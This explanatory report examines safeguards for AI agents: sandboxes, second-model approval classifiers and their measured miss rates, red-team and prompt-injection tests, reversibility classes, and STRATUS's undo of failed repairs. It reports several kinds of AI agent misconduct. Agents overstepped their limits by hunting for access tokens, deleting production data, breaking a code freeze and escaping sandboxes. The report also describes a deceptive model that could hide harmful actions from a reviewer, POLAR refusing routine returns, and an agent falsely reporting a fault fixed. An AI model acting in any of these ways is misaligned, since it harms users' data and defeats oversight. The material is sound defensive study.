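Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools run outside it, as do local MCP servers, which connect the agent to other software. If a developer connects the agent to a live database through one of these servers, the sandbox doesn't restrict what the agent does there. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine puts everything inside one boundary. The agent can still change any project folder the user makes writable, as Anthropic points out, and a sandboxed command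 can delete that folder.

If its sandbox fails to start, Claude Code runs commands without one by default. Organisations that require the sandbox can change a setting so that the program exits instead. The sandbox can serve as a hard limit only if this setting has been changed.

Sandboxes reduce the number of interruptions. TrueFoundry reports that they cut permission prompts by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal testing, while Cursor's *Agent sandboxing* reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the products.

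### Approval by a second model

The other 720 actions in OpenAI's snapshot needed something the sandbox didn't permit. Under manual approval, each would have interrupted a person. Auto-review, OpenAI's version of automatic approval, sent them to a separate AI agent, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Auto-review therefore cut interruptions from 720 to three, a 240-fold reduction, which is roughly in line with the 200-fold reduction that Trębacz and colleagues report.

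Claude Code's auto mode doesn't require a sandbox. For each action, it first applies the user's rules, then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project. Nearly everything else goes to the second model, a classifier that decides whether to allow or block the action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier doesn't see the agent's own comments, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. To guard against prompt injection, it doesn't see the contents of files and web pages either. As a result, it sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of something it is trying to delete or made it up.

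When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the classifier returns no usable result, Claude Code doesn't run the action, which is safer than the sandbox's default response to failure.

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch an agent that tries to help but does more than the user wanted. In one example from the company's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other access tokens. Auto mode should block that search, which closely resembles what happened before the PocketOS deletion. The default list of blocked actions also includes Terraform's destroy command, which wiped the DataTalks.Club platform.

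The classifier also enforces restrictions that a user states in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", it blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction. No such mechanism enforced the code freeze at Replit. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the restriction is lost if the program shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic advises adding a deny rule when the user needs a firm guarantee.

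Codex's reviewer has a narrower job, since it reviews only actions that already need approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant." According to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026, approval requests still go to the user unless someone changes the setting. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) reports that Cursor made its own Auto-review the default that same month. If Cursor's classifier blocks an action that the agent still judges sensible, Cursor prompts the user. Cursor's *Run Modes* warns that the classifier sometimes allows actions it should block and blocks actions it should allow, and that it is not a security boundary.

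### How often the second model is wrong

A classifier can block a harmless action or let through a dangerous one. Anthropic measured both kinds of error before releasing auto mode. It counted false alarms on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It counted misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

The classifier has a fast first stage that flags anything suspicious and a slower second stage that reasons about what the first one flagged. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the oversteps. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent, which Anthropic accepted in return for far fewer interruptions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said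 as permission.

Seventeen percent of 52 is only nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Later tests, by Anthropic and others, gave very different results:

| Test | Cases | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real oversteps | 52 | 17% |
| Claude Code, artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, commands planted in a study of testers | 1,053 | 11% |
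| Codex, artificial oversteps | Not given | 9.7% |
| Codex, artificial prompt injections | Not given | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, ambiguous infrastructure tasks | 128 scenarios | 81% |

The last row comes from an outside test in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review*. The testers wrote scenarios in which the user's permission was unclear, so an 81 percent miss rate isn't what to expect in ordinary work. They also ran the test before Anthropic strengthened the classifier in the summer. But the test exposed a gap in auto mode's design, which doesn't send edits to project files to the classifier. Many of the risky changes went through such edits. Anthropic exempts these edits because a developer can review them later in a version control system such as git. That reasoning is sound for ordinary source code, but less so for a configuration file that another system acts on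 before anyone has reviewed it.

The summer improvements followed a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier and told Anthropic which attacks worked. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo designed those attacks to find failures, so 7 percent isn't an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

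OpenAI's lowest miss rate, 0.7 percent, covers only three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, exposing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues include destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate rises to 9.8 percent, although they consider many of those cases too minor to block. They also warn that the reviewer can't protect against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

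### What product checkpoints restore

When checks miss a bad action, the user needs a way to undo it. Claude Code makes a checkpoint each time the user sends a message, and the user can restore the files, the conversation or both with the rewind command. It keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them after about 30 days.

A checkpoint covers only the changes that the agent made with its file-editing tools. Anthropic says that rewinding doesn't undo changes that shell commands make to files. It also usually doesn't undo edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. The documentation doesn't discuss databases or outside services, but checkpoints must exclude them too, because they hold only copies of files. Replit's checkpoints do include the development database.

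These limits matter most in accept-edits mode, where the agent can delete files inside the project with a shell command without asking, and checkpoints don't record those deletions. Auto mode has more safeguards. The classifier's default rules forbid permanently destroying files that existed before the session. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code also checks git for uncommitted changes (those not yet saved to the project's history) and passes the result to the classifier.

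Anthropic tells users to keep relying on version control for permanent history. OpenAI's security documentation for Codex also relies on git for undoing changes, and advises developers to commit often so that they can go back in small steps. Codex recommends read-only access when a folder has no version control. Its default sandbox also stops the agent from writing to git's own records, so the agent's sandboxed commands can't change the history. PocketOS had no such separation between its data and its backups. Git still can't restore uncommitted work or anything outside the project.

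All the tests in the table measure the share of errors that a guardrail blocks (g in the earlier formula). None measures the share of the remaining errors that a user can recover from (r).

### Whether frequent prompts still protect anyone

All three companies justify fewer prompts by citing approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop reading them. Cursor adds that this gets worse when an engineer has to switch between several agents. Trębacz and colleagues argue that irritated users also turn protections off altogether. The figures for Claude Code fit that claim, with a quarter of interactive sessions starting in bypass mode by mid-2026.

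Users approved 93 percent of prompts in Anthropic's March figures and 97 percent in its August figures. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so these rates alone don't show carelessness. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that people push back when asked about the direction of the work, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

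In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers also paid less attention over time, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

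Removing prompts removes the last check by a person, but in this study that check added very little. Most of the dangerous commands the testers caught were ones the classifier also blocked. They caught only six that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the commands that auto mode missed.

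Still, the testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer would probably read a command more carefully if it targeted the company's only database. In its March post, Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. It still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

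Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

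The results support replacing routine prompts with automatic review, but not removing approval gates for rare, serious actions. A person who gets three requests a day may well read them more carefully than someone who gets a hundred, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Model judgement and hard limits

Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will eventually deserve the same permissions as employees. The case for relying on a model's judgement is that fixed limits can't account for what the user wants. Sending code to a repository may be routine or a serious leak, depending on who can read the repository. A sandbox strict enough to prevent every leak would also prevent much of the work. Anthropic also found that each new capability needs its own configuration.

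Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested. In bypass mode, an average of 0.09 percent succeeded, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. Automatic review made a larger difference for Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where it cut the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. OpenAI has since released a newer version of its reviewer.

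But resisting an attacker is a different skill from understanding what a user has permitted. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, argues that agents can't yet be trusted to decide whether a user would want an action, so it sandboxes the agent's terminal by default. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a warning in an agent's instructions doesn't restrict its access.

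In an engineering post from May 2026, Anthropic wrote that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The company had seen its own models escape a sandbox while trying to help. This is a reason to doubt a model's judgement, but it also shows that a hard limit works only if it is well built.

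The companies use both. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company combines a sandbox with Auto-review for its own staff. The measured error rates suggest when to rely on each. Suppose an agent tries to delete something important ten times in a year. A reviewer that misses 17 percent of such attempts would let one or two through. A login without permission to delete would let none through, but it would also block every deletion the user wanted. That restriction makes sense for a production database and its backups, which an agent rarely has a good reason to delete. It would be too strict for the temporary files that a coding agent creates and removes all day, where a wrong decision wastes a few minutes.

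## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

To decide which actions need a hard limit, an organisation has to judge, before an agent acts, how difficult a mistake would be to fix. Waghmare and Sufi, of Two Much Labs in Singapore, published a method for this in November 2026. They sort each of an agent's tool calls into one of five classes, R0 to R4, and suggest how much autonomy to allow for each class.

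### The five classes

| Class | What can be done afterwards | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing needs undoing | Viewing the changes staged in git | The agent acts |
| R1, restorable | Put back the exact earlier state | Making a git commit | The agent acts, then reports it |
| R2, compensable | Reach an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | The agent asks, or stays within an approved budget |
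| R3, hard to recover | Recover only with a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clearing git's staging area | The agent asks every time |
| R4, irreversible | Neither recall the action nor compensate for it | Running a command that writes to a database | The agent never acts without explicit authorisation |

Creating a table is R2 because deleting it can leave a trace. If the table numbered its rows automatically, the database program SQLite keeps an empty internal table after the deletion. Git's staging area holds the changes a developer has picked for the next commit. If a developer stages a file and edits it further, and an agent then clears the staging area, adding the file again stages the newer version and the developer's earlier selection is lost.

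The worst effect a call can have determines its class, so the database tool, which accepts commands that destroy data, is R4. R3 also includes any change to access rights, credentials or the availability of a service.

A call's class is based on the call working as requested, so it doesn't account for faulty tools. The class also depends on who makes the call. An administrator might reopen a closed account in a minute, but closing that account is R3 for an agent without administrator rights.

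### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for R1. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Whoever took the action must already be able to restore that state without help. And no outsider may have seen the change, received it or acted on it. An audit log can meet the first requirement without meeting either of the others.

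Suppose the shop's agent edits a private file of notes about suppliers. If the agent has a saved copy and is allowed to overwrite the file, the edit is R1. Without a copy, the old text may be lost permanently.

A $60 refund to the wrong customer cannot be R1, because an outsider has received the money. If the shop has the right to charge the customer's card again, the refund is probably R2. If the shop has to ask for the money back, the refund is R3, because the result depends on the customer. Waghmare and Sufi warn that the existence of a refund or delete operation does not show that an action's consequences are limited.

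A sent email is R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the recipient may already have read it. The same applies to any intended delivery of content to outsiders. An incidental notification doesn't by itself make an action R4. If moving a meeting triggers an automatic notice, for example, the class depends on whether the agent can move the meeting back. Waghmare and Sufi concede that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

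### Unknown tools and saved copies

The classifier rates any tool it does not recognise as R4, or irreversible. Someone may then have to approve a harmless action, but that is better than mistaking a destructive tool for a harmless one, which could lead to the loss of a database.

Rules can lower the class for particular uses of a tool, but each rule has to describe a specific safe form. Checking that a command contains no alarming words is not enough, because even a database command that begins with SELECT, which normally only reads data, can call a function that changes something.

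A saved copy can also lower an action's class to R1. The organisation declares what it will save, how it will restore the copy and how long it will keep it. Before the agent acts, the software must confirm that the copy exists. If the copy fails, the action goes back to its original class. A copy of a file cannot lower the class of a payment or a disclosure made in the same step.

The classifier checks only that it has received this confirmation. It doesn't make the copy or test whether the copy works, so the organisation still needs restore drills.

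### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with AI assistance, for 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 and rated 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence.

| Class in the registry | Tools | Share of registry | Rated in the review | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
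| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |
| Total | 536 | 100% | 148 | 75 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are R4 and only 31 are R1. If the labels are roughly right, few of these tools make changes that can be exactly reversed. However, these figures count tools rather than uses, and an agent may use one tool a thousand times as often as another.

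The two sets of labels match in 75 cases, about half, but they are not independent. Sufi co-authored the scheme, and he made 139 of the 148 ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, so both sets relied heavily on AI. At least one suggestion was wrong, rating a browser search tool as harmless although it can write its results to a file. No second person rated the tools, so nobody knows whether two organisations would classify them the same way.

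The matches are also concentrated at the two ends of the scale, where the review confirmed 58 of 68 labels, compared with only 17 of 80 in the middle. Because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, it overstates the disagreement across the registry. Weighted by the number of tools in each class, the match rate would be about 74 percent. But the review kept only one of the 31 tools in R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking, and moved the other 30 to stricter classes.

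Tool makers already supply some labels. The Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four hints, which cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. None of them covers how to undo a change. Software should assume the worst about a tool without hints, but the protocol's maintainers report that products differ in how strictly they do so. The maintainers also stress that a server can supply false hints and that hints don't enforce anything.

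Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the hints with the registry, and the classes differed for 118. In 20 cases, the hints would have let an agent proceed where the registry required approval. Ten of those were tools that the hints mark as read-only and the registry marks as irreversible. In 41 cases, the hints would have required approval where the registry did not. Because the registry is itself a draft, these figures show how much the choice of labels matters, but not which labels are correct.

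### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how such a policy would behave by applying it to 2,158 recorded runs of an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About half came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents, and the rest from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The researchers counted the points at which each policy would have asked for approval, without running the agent again.

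The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these successes to a particular action. They compared a simple rule that requires approval before any write action with a guard that also takes into account what has happened earlier in the session. Once the agent has read data, the guard classifies any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

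| Policy | Attack actions stopped for approval, out of 29 | Approval points in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Web pages treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard's whole advantage depends on treating fetching a web page as a possible disclosure. Fetching a page sends a request to someone else's server, and an attacker can trick an agent into putting private data in the web address. When the researchers counted web retrieval as ordinary reading, coverage fell back to 18.

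That treatment is reasonable because the danger comes from combining tools. The Model Context Protocol maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A tool that searches emails is far riskier in a session that can also fetch web pages, and a label on that tool alone can't reflect the added risk.

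The extra approvals came from tasks in a simulated Slack workplace, where approval points in benign runs rose from 34 to 47, or 38 percent. All 11 additional catches came from the same tasks. Approval points fell by four in another set of office tasks, so the net increase was only nine in 1,209 runs. A company whose agents browse the web all day should expect an increase closer to the Slack figure.

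Stopping for approval also doesn't stop an attack unless the person refuses, which few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

### When restoring the past erases later work

Waghmare and Sufi's most useful experiments tested recovery itself. In one, an agent edited a file and a second writer sometimes changed it afterwards. The researchers then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit: restoring the whole saved file, restoring it only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit, and merging, which compared the saved original, the agent's version and the current file to separate the two sets of changes. The result for each combination of method and second-writer action was the same in all four versions of the test file.

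| Later change by someone else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a different paragraph | Later work erased | Nothing restored, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work erased | Nothing restored, later work kept | Nothing restored, later work kept |

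Restoring a whole file from a saved copy can erase a colleague's afternoon of work, and the result will still match the copy byte for byte. A restore drill that checks only for this match would pass despite the loss, so a drill should include changes made after the mistake.

In git, an agent made a commit and a contributor added another on top of it. The usual command for undoing the last commit then removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stayed on disk. The same command also failed to restore git's record of an unfinished merge, so even the standard example of an R1 action has an exception.

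In SQLite, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but also erased the other person's row. Reversing a changed value worked better because the researchers made the reversal conditional. For example, if an agent wrongly cuts a lamp's price from $60 to $50, the correction restores $60 only if the price is still $50. Such corrections worked when someone had edited a different row, and did nothing when someone had since changed the same row.

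These were small, deliberately chosen tests. The writers took turns, so the tests don't cover a change saved between the check and the restoration. PocketOS would have had the same problem on a larger scale if it had restored its recovered database over bookings customers had entered in the meantime.

Later work also makes it harder to settle reversibility in advance. Zhai and colleagues calculate a reversibility ratio for a whole task, which they treat as fixed by the task's tools and known before the agent starts. But dropping a new table cleanly reversed its creation only until another person used the table. Whether closing a browser tab could be undone depended on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. A class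 assigned beforehand is therefore at best a forecast, which has to be checked again when someone wants to undo the action.

### POLAR: looking for a way back before acting

A label records someone's judgement that an action can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) instead has software look for a way to undo each tool call before allowing it. A person first writes down how each tool's effects relate to those of other tools. When the agent proposes an action, the software checks these relations against the current state and tries to assemble a sequence of steps that would reverse the action.

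Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. A step with an exact inverse scores w, the curator's confidence in the relation. A step that can only be compensated for scores w × (1 − loss), where loss is what remains afterward, such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.81. A step that uses up something irreplaceable or sends something to the outside world scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The tested version refuses any call that scores below 0.80.

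They tried it on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service with six models, most of them small. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, scored from 0 to 1, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points. The two strongest did worse there, and in retail they lost more than half their scores, with one falling from 0.455 to 0.213.

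This may be because POLAR blocks actions an agent needs to take to do its job. In the log of 1,745 blocked calls, the call it blocked most often for any one model was returning a delivered order, followed by exchanging one. Customers ask for both every day, though neither can be cleanly undone.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. Kang and colleagues tested a version that recognised only exact inverses. The airline tools have no exact inverses, so this version refused almost every change. It raised scores by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Perhaps weak agents make so many wrong bookings that stopping them from booking at all raises their scores. The benchmark did not measure prevented harm, and the software never carried out the reversals it found.

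POLAR records why it refused each call, and an auditor can inspect that record. But its results are evidence against using irreversibility as grounds for automatic refusal. Waghmare and Sufi's policy would instead require asking a person about a return. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks for consent, but their surviving records are too inconsistent to show how well it works.

### Tools that declare their own undo

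Both systems depend on an outsider's description of how a tool behaves. The company that runs a service knows better what it can reverse and for how long. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a command line that accepts ordinary language, proposes that every service offer an undo operation for each operation that changes something. The service's response would include the conditions for undoing the action, such as a time limit. If one request sets off several others, the service would report the earliest deadline. A travel site that can cancel a hotel within 48 hours and a flight within 24 would report 24 hours for the whole trip.

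If published in advance, a declaration of this kind would have shown PocketOS's agent that a deletion through Railway's API had no undo window. But Gyawali and colleagues describe the information as arriving with the service's response, which is too late if the action is irreversible. They also expect some services to offer no undo, and others to reverse an action but keep the payment.

For local files, the design saves the old version of everything a command changes, so a user can undo that command much later without undoing the ones that followed. Version numbers would show whether someone has changed a file since the command ran, but not whether a newer program depends on a program the user is about to remove.

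*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) implements declared undo for several agents that share a system. Each tool has one part that saves whatever a reversal will need, one that performs the action, and one that reverses it. A tool that deletes a database must first copy its structure and contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards. *Always-On Agents* similarly notes that, across the wider field, systems that record too little when they act lack what they need to roll back later.

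When one agent's change arrives out of order, CoAgent undoes the later changes, applies the missing one and then reapplies the others. This can protect later work, but only if every change goes through the system, because CoAgent can't detect edits that a colleague makes directly to the database.

Lyu and colleagues mark external emails and payments as unrecoverable, and delay them until agents earlier in the order have finished. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested the value of such a delay in *Atomix*. In their example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the flight reservation fails, the system can cancel the others but can't unsend the email. Their software therefore holds the email until the rest of the task has succeeded.

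In 500 trials where the email should not have gone out, none did, compared with 400 under compensation alone. When the researchers deliberately gave the email the wrong class, 300 went out, so the protection depends on correct classification. The system still delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. A delay helps only if the error is discovered before the system releases the message. If every booking succeeds but the agent has written to the wrong customer, the email still goes out. *Cordon* (2026) has the same limit. It provides true rollback only for recoverable local state and leaves external effects to audits or compensation once they have left the system.

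### Why a reversible action can still be severe

An action that can be undone can still do harm in the meantime, and its reversibility class doesn't measure that harm. Suppose the shop's agent charges a customer $5,000 instead of $50. The shop can refund the difference, so the action is R2, but the customer's rent payment may bounce before the money returns. Similarly, PocketOS got all its data back, but its customers still spent a Saturday without booking records. In the earlier formula, this kind of harm belongs in C, the cost of an error the shop recovers from. A company that counts only staff time will underestimate C.

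Some actions that can't be undone do little harm. An order confirmation is R4 because nobody can unsend it, but a wrong one usually needs only a short apology. If the shop followed the suggested policy without exceptions, its agent could never answer a customer on its own. Waghmare and Sufi allow explicit authorisation of R4 actions and say reversibility should not replace judgements about severity or limits specific to a business. Their R3 class somewhat blurs the distinction between reversibility and severity, since it includes every change to access or availability, even those that are easy to reverse.

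The shop therefore has to limit the agent's actions by size as well as by whether they can be undone. It could let the agent send order confirmations from a fixed template, but require approval for any charge above $200, even though the shop can refund all charges.

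## An agent that repairs cloud services and undoes its failed repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that looks for faults in cloud services, tries to repair them without asking anyone, and reverses its changes when a repair fails. The software in POLAR searched for ways to undo an agent's actions but never carried them out. STRATUS's safety rule is that a repair attempt must not leave the system in a worse state than before.

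### The case for repairing without approval

Engineers who keep online services running decide which alerts matter, what caused them and what to change. Chen and colleagues argue that people can hardly keep up with this work at cloud scale. A large computing cluster has hundreds of machine failures and thousands of disk failures, and even a few minutes of downtime can be expensive.

Waiting for approval also does more harm during an outage than in most office work. A coding agent that waits ten minutes for permission usually just finishes ten minutes later, but the same wait during an outage leaves customers without the service for ten more minutes. STRATUS may need up to ten attempts to fix one fault, so an engineer who had to approve each attempt could face ten plans in a row in the middle of the night.

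Speed is a weaker argument, because a good engineer who was already awake might be faster. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS took an average of about 14 minutes per problem on one set of tests and 29 minutes on another.

### Four agents and a severity score

STRATUS gives each agent one job. A detection agent notices the fault, a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, a mitigation agent attempts the repair, and an undo agent reverses failed attempts. An ordinary program controls which agent runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read logs and other information, while the mitigation and undo agents can change the system.

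To tell whether a repair has made things worse, STRATUS needs a measure of how bad things are. For a system in state s, the severity is:

μ(s) = w1·|A| + w2·|V| + w3·|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about things like uptime), and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w1, w2 and w3 can be any positive numbers. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

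Suppose an operator sets the weights at 1 for each alert, 2 for each broken agreement and 5 for each unhealthy machine. With four alerts, three broken agreements and one unhealthy machine, the severity is 4 + 6 + 5 = 15.

### Transactional no-regression

Chen and colleagues call their rule transactional no-regression. Each repair attempt is a transaction of at most K commands. The mitigation agent records the system's state, s_pre, before the first command and measures the severity, μ, of the new state, s_post, after the last. It keeps the changes if the system is still running and the severity has not increased, meaning μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre). Otherwise it tells the undo agent to restore s_pre.

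If b is the severity when STRATUS first detects the fault, the rule guarantees that μ(s) ≤ b for every state s outside a running attempt. This holds because reading information changes nothing, an attempt that STRATUS keeps ends with severity no higher than when it began, and an attempt that it undoes ends with the same severity as when it began.

Severity can rise during an attempt, with no upper limit. In one of the paper's examples, the agent shuts down every copy of a program, installs a new version and starts three copies again. Severity rises from 15 to 22, then falls to 11. The paper calls the values in between "hidden" because the other agents don't see them, but customers would notice the worse service. Undoing a failed attempt doesn't change the service customers have already received.

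The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The first three in this table are explicit in the paper, and the proof relies on the fourth:

| Assumption | How STRATUS tries to meet it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Only one agent changes the system at a time | A lock admits either the mitigation agent or the undo agent | Engineers and other software, which don't use the lock |
| Undo restores the earlier state exactly | STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can | Data inside applications, and effects on outside services |
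| Attempts are short | The limit K is 20 commands | Time, since one command can take many minutes |
| Nothing changes while agents only read | The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only commands | A fault that spreads by itself |

If a fault spreads while the diagnosis agent is reading logs, severity can rise above b even though no agent has changed anything. The next attempt would then start from that higher severity and could end there. So at best, the rule limits the harm the agents cause, not the harm from the original fault.

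The hardest assumption to meet is that STRATUS can undo its changes exactly. STRATUS bans some commands, such as deleting a namespace, which holds a whole group of services. It also moves files to a backup disk instead of deleting them. Many other changes are easy to reverse in Kubernetes, the cloud software on which the researchers tested STRATUS. An operator gives Kubernetes a description of how the system should look, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the system to match it. STRATUS undoes a change by restoring the old description.

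However, restoring the description of a database server doesn't recover records deleted from the database. Chen and colleagues concede that such cases may need compensation, and that their list of banned commands may miss some destructive ones. Their definition of undo also excludes the state in which everything is down, although the rule calls for an undo after a crash. If Kubernetes has stopped responding, the undo agent may be unable to act.

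The command limit is based on an experiment. The GPT-4o version solved none of the test problems with a limit of three steps and 53.5 percent with a limit of ten. Results improved little beyond 15 steps, so a limit of 20 has little effect on performance.

### One failed repair, step by step

The paper illustrates the abort decision with a faulty program. The agent shuts down the running copies, installs a broken version and starts three copies of it. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Because severity is now higher than at the start, the mitigation agent aborts, and the undo agent returns severity to 15.

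In one logged test, the testers set up a hotel-booking application and removed the storage classes it needed. These settings tell Kubernetes where to create disks, and without them the application's databases couldn't start.

The mitigation agent first suspected a network fault and reported the problem solved without having changed anything. An automatic check sent 117 requests to the application, and all of them failed. The agent then found that a storage class named "geo-storage" was missing. It created one with a setting for Amazon's cloud, but the test system wasn't running there, so the databases still couldn't start.

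STRATUS keeps a stack of the changes it makes. Each entry holds the command, the type of object it changed and that object's earlier state. When the final check of this attempt found 12 problems, the undo agent took the only entry off the stack and deleted the storage class. Had there been several entries, it would have worked backwards through them, much as a saga runs its compensating steps in reverse. The undo agent makes no judgement of its own, and Chen and colleagues call it "arguably not intelligent". That is probably an advantage, because it leaves a model less room to make a second mistake.

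Kubernetes doesn't let anyone change this setting on an existing storage class, so without the undo, the incorrect storage class would have blocked the correct one.

For the second attempt, the mitigation agent received a summary of the first. The summary still listed "geo-storage" as unrecognised by Kubernetes, although the undo agent had just deleted it. The agent wasted a step restarting a healthy service. Then it listed the available storage classes, found that all six it needed were missing, and created them with a setting that worked. Five minutes later, all 117 test requests succeeded.

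STRATUS was stricter here than its formal rule. The useless storage class may not have raised the severity, in which case the rule would have let it stay, but STRATUS removed it because the application still didn't work. It kept the needless restart, however, because the second attempt succeeded as a whole.

### How much the undo contributed

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the repair problems in two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which create faults in small working copies of cloud systems. They compared it with the agent that each benchmark supplies.

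| Agent | Model | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | GPT-4o | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS | GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 19.4% |
| STRATUS | Llama 3.3 | 23.1% | 28.0% |
| Benchmark's own agent | GPT-4o | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| Benchmark's own agent | GPT-4o mini | 7.7% | Not given |
| Benchmark's own agent | Llama 3.3 | 15.4% | 5.7% |

They then removed parts of the GPT-4o version to find out what was responsible:

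| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab problems solved | ITBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

On AIOpsLab, retrying from a damaged state barely helped, but undoing the damage before retrying tripled the number of solved problems. Undo can therefore make an agent more capable as well as safer, because the agent can try an uncertain repair and start over if it fails.

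On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight of the 18 problems, the fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected programs, so there was little damage to undo. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work on real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or a broken disk.

The AIOpsLab result is encouraging but imprecise. The test had only 13 problems, so each one changes the success rate by almost eight percentage points. The 69.2 percent also comes from the best setting the researchers tried. When they raised the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, the rate fell to between 33 and 56 percent. They did not measure how often a failed repair left the system worse, which is what the rule is supposed to prevent.

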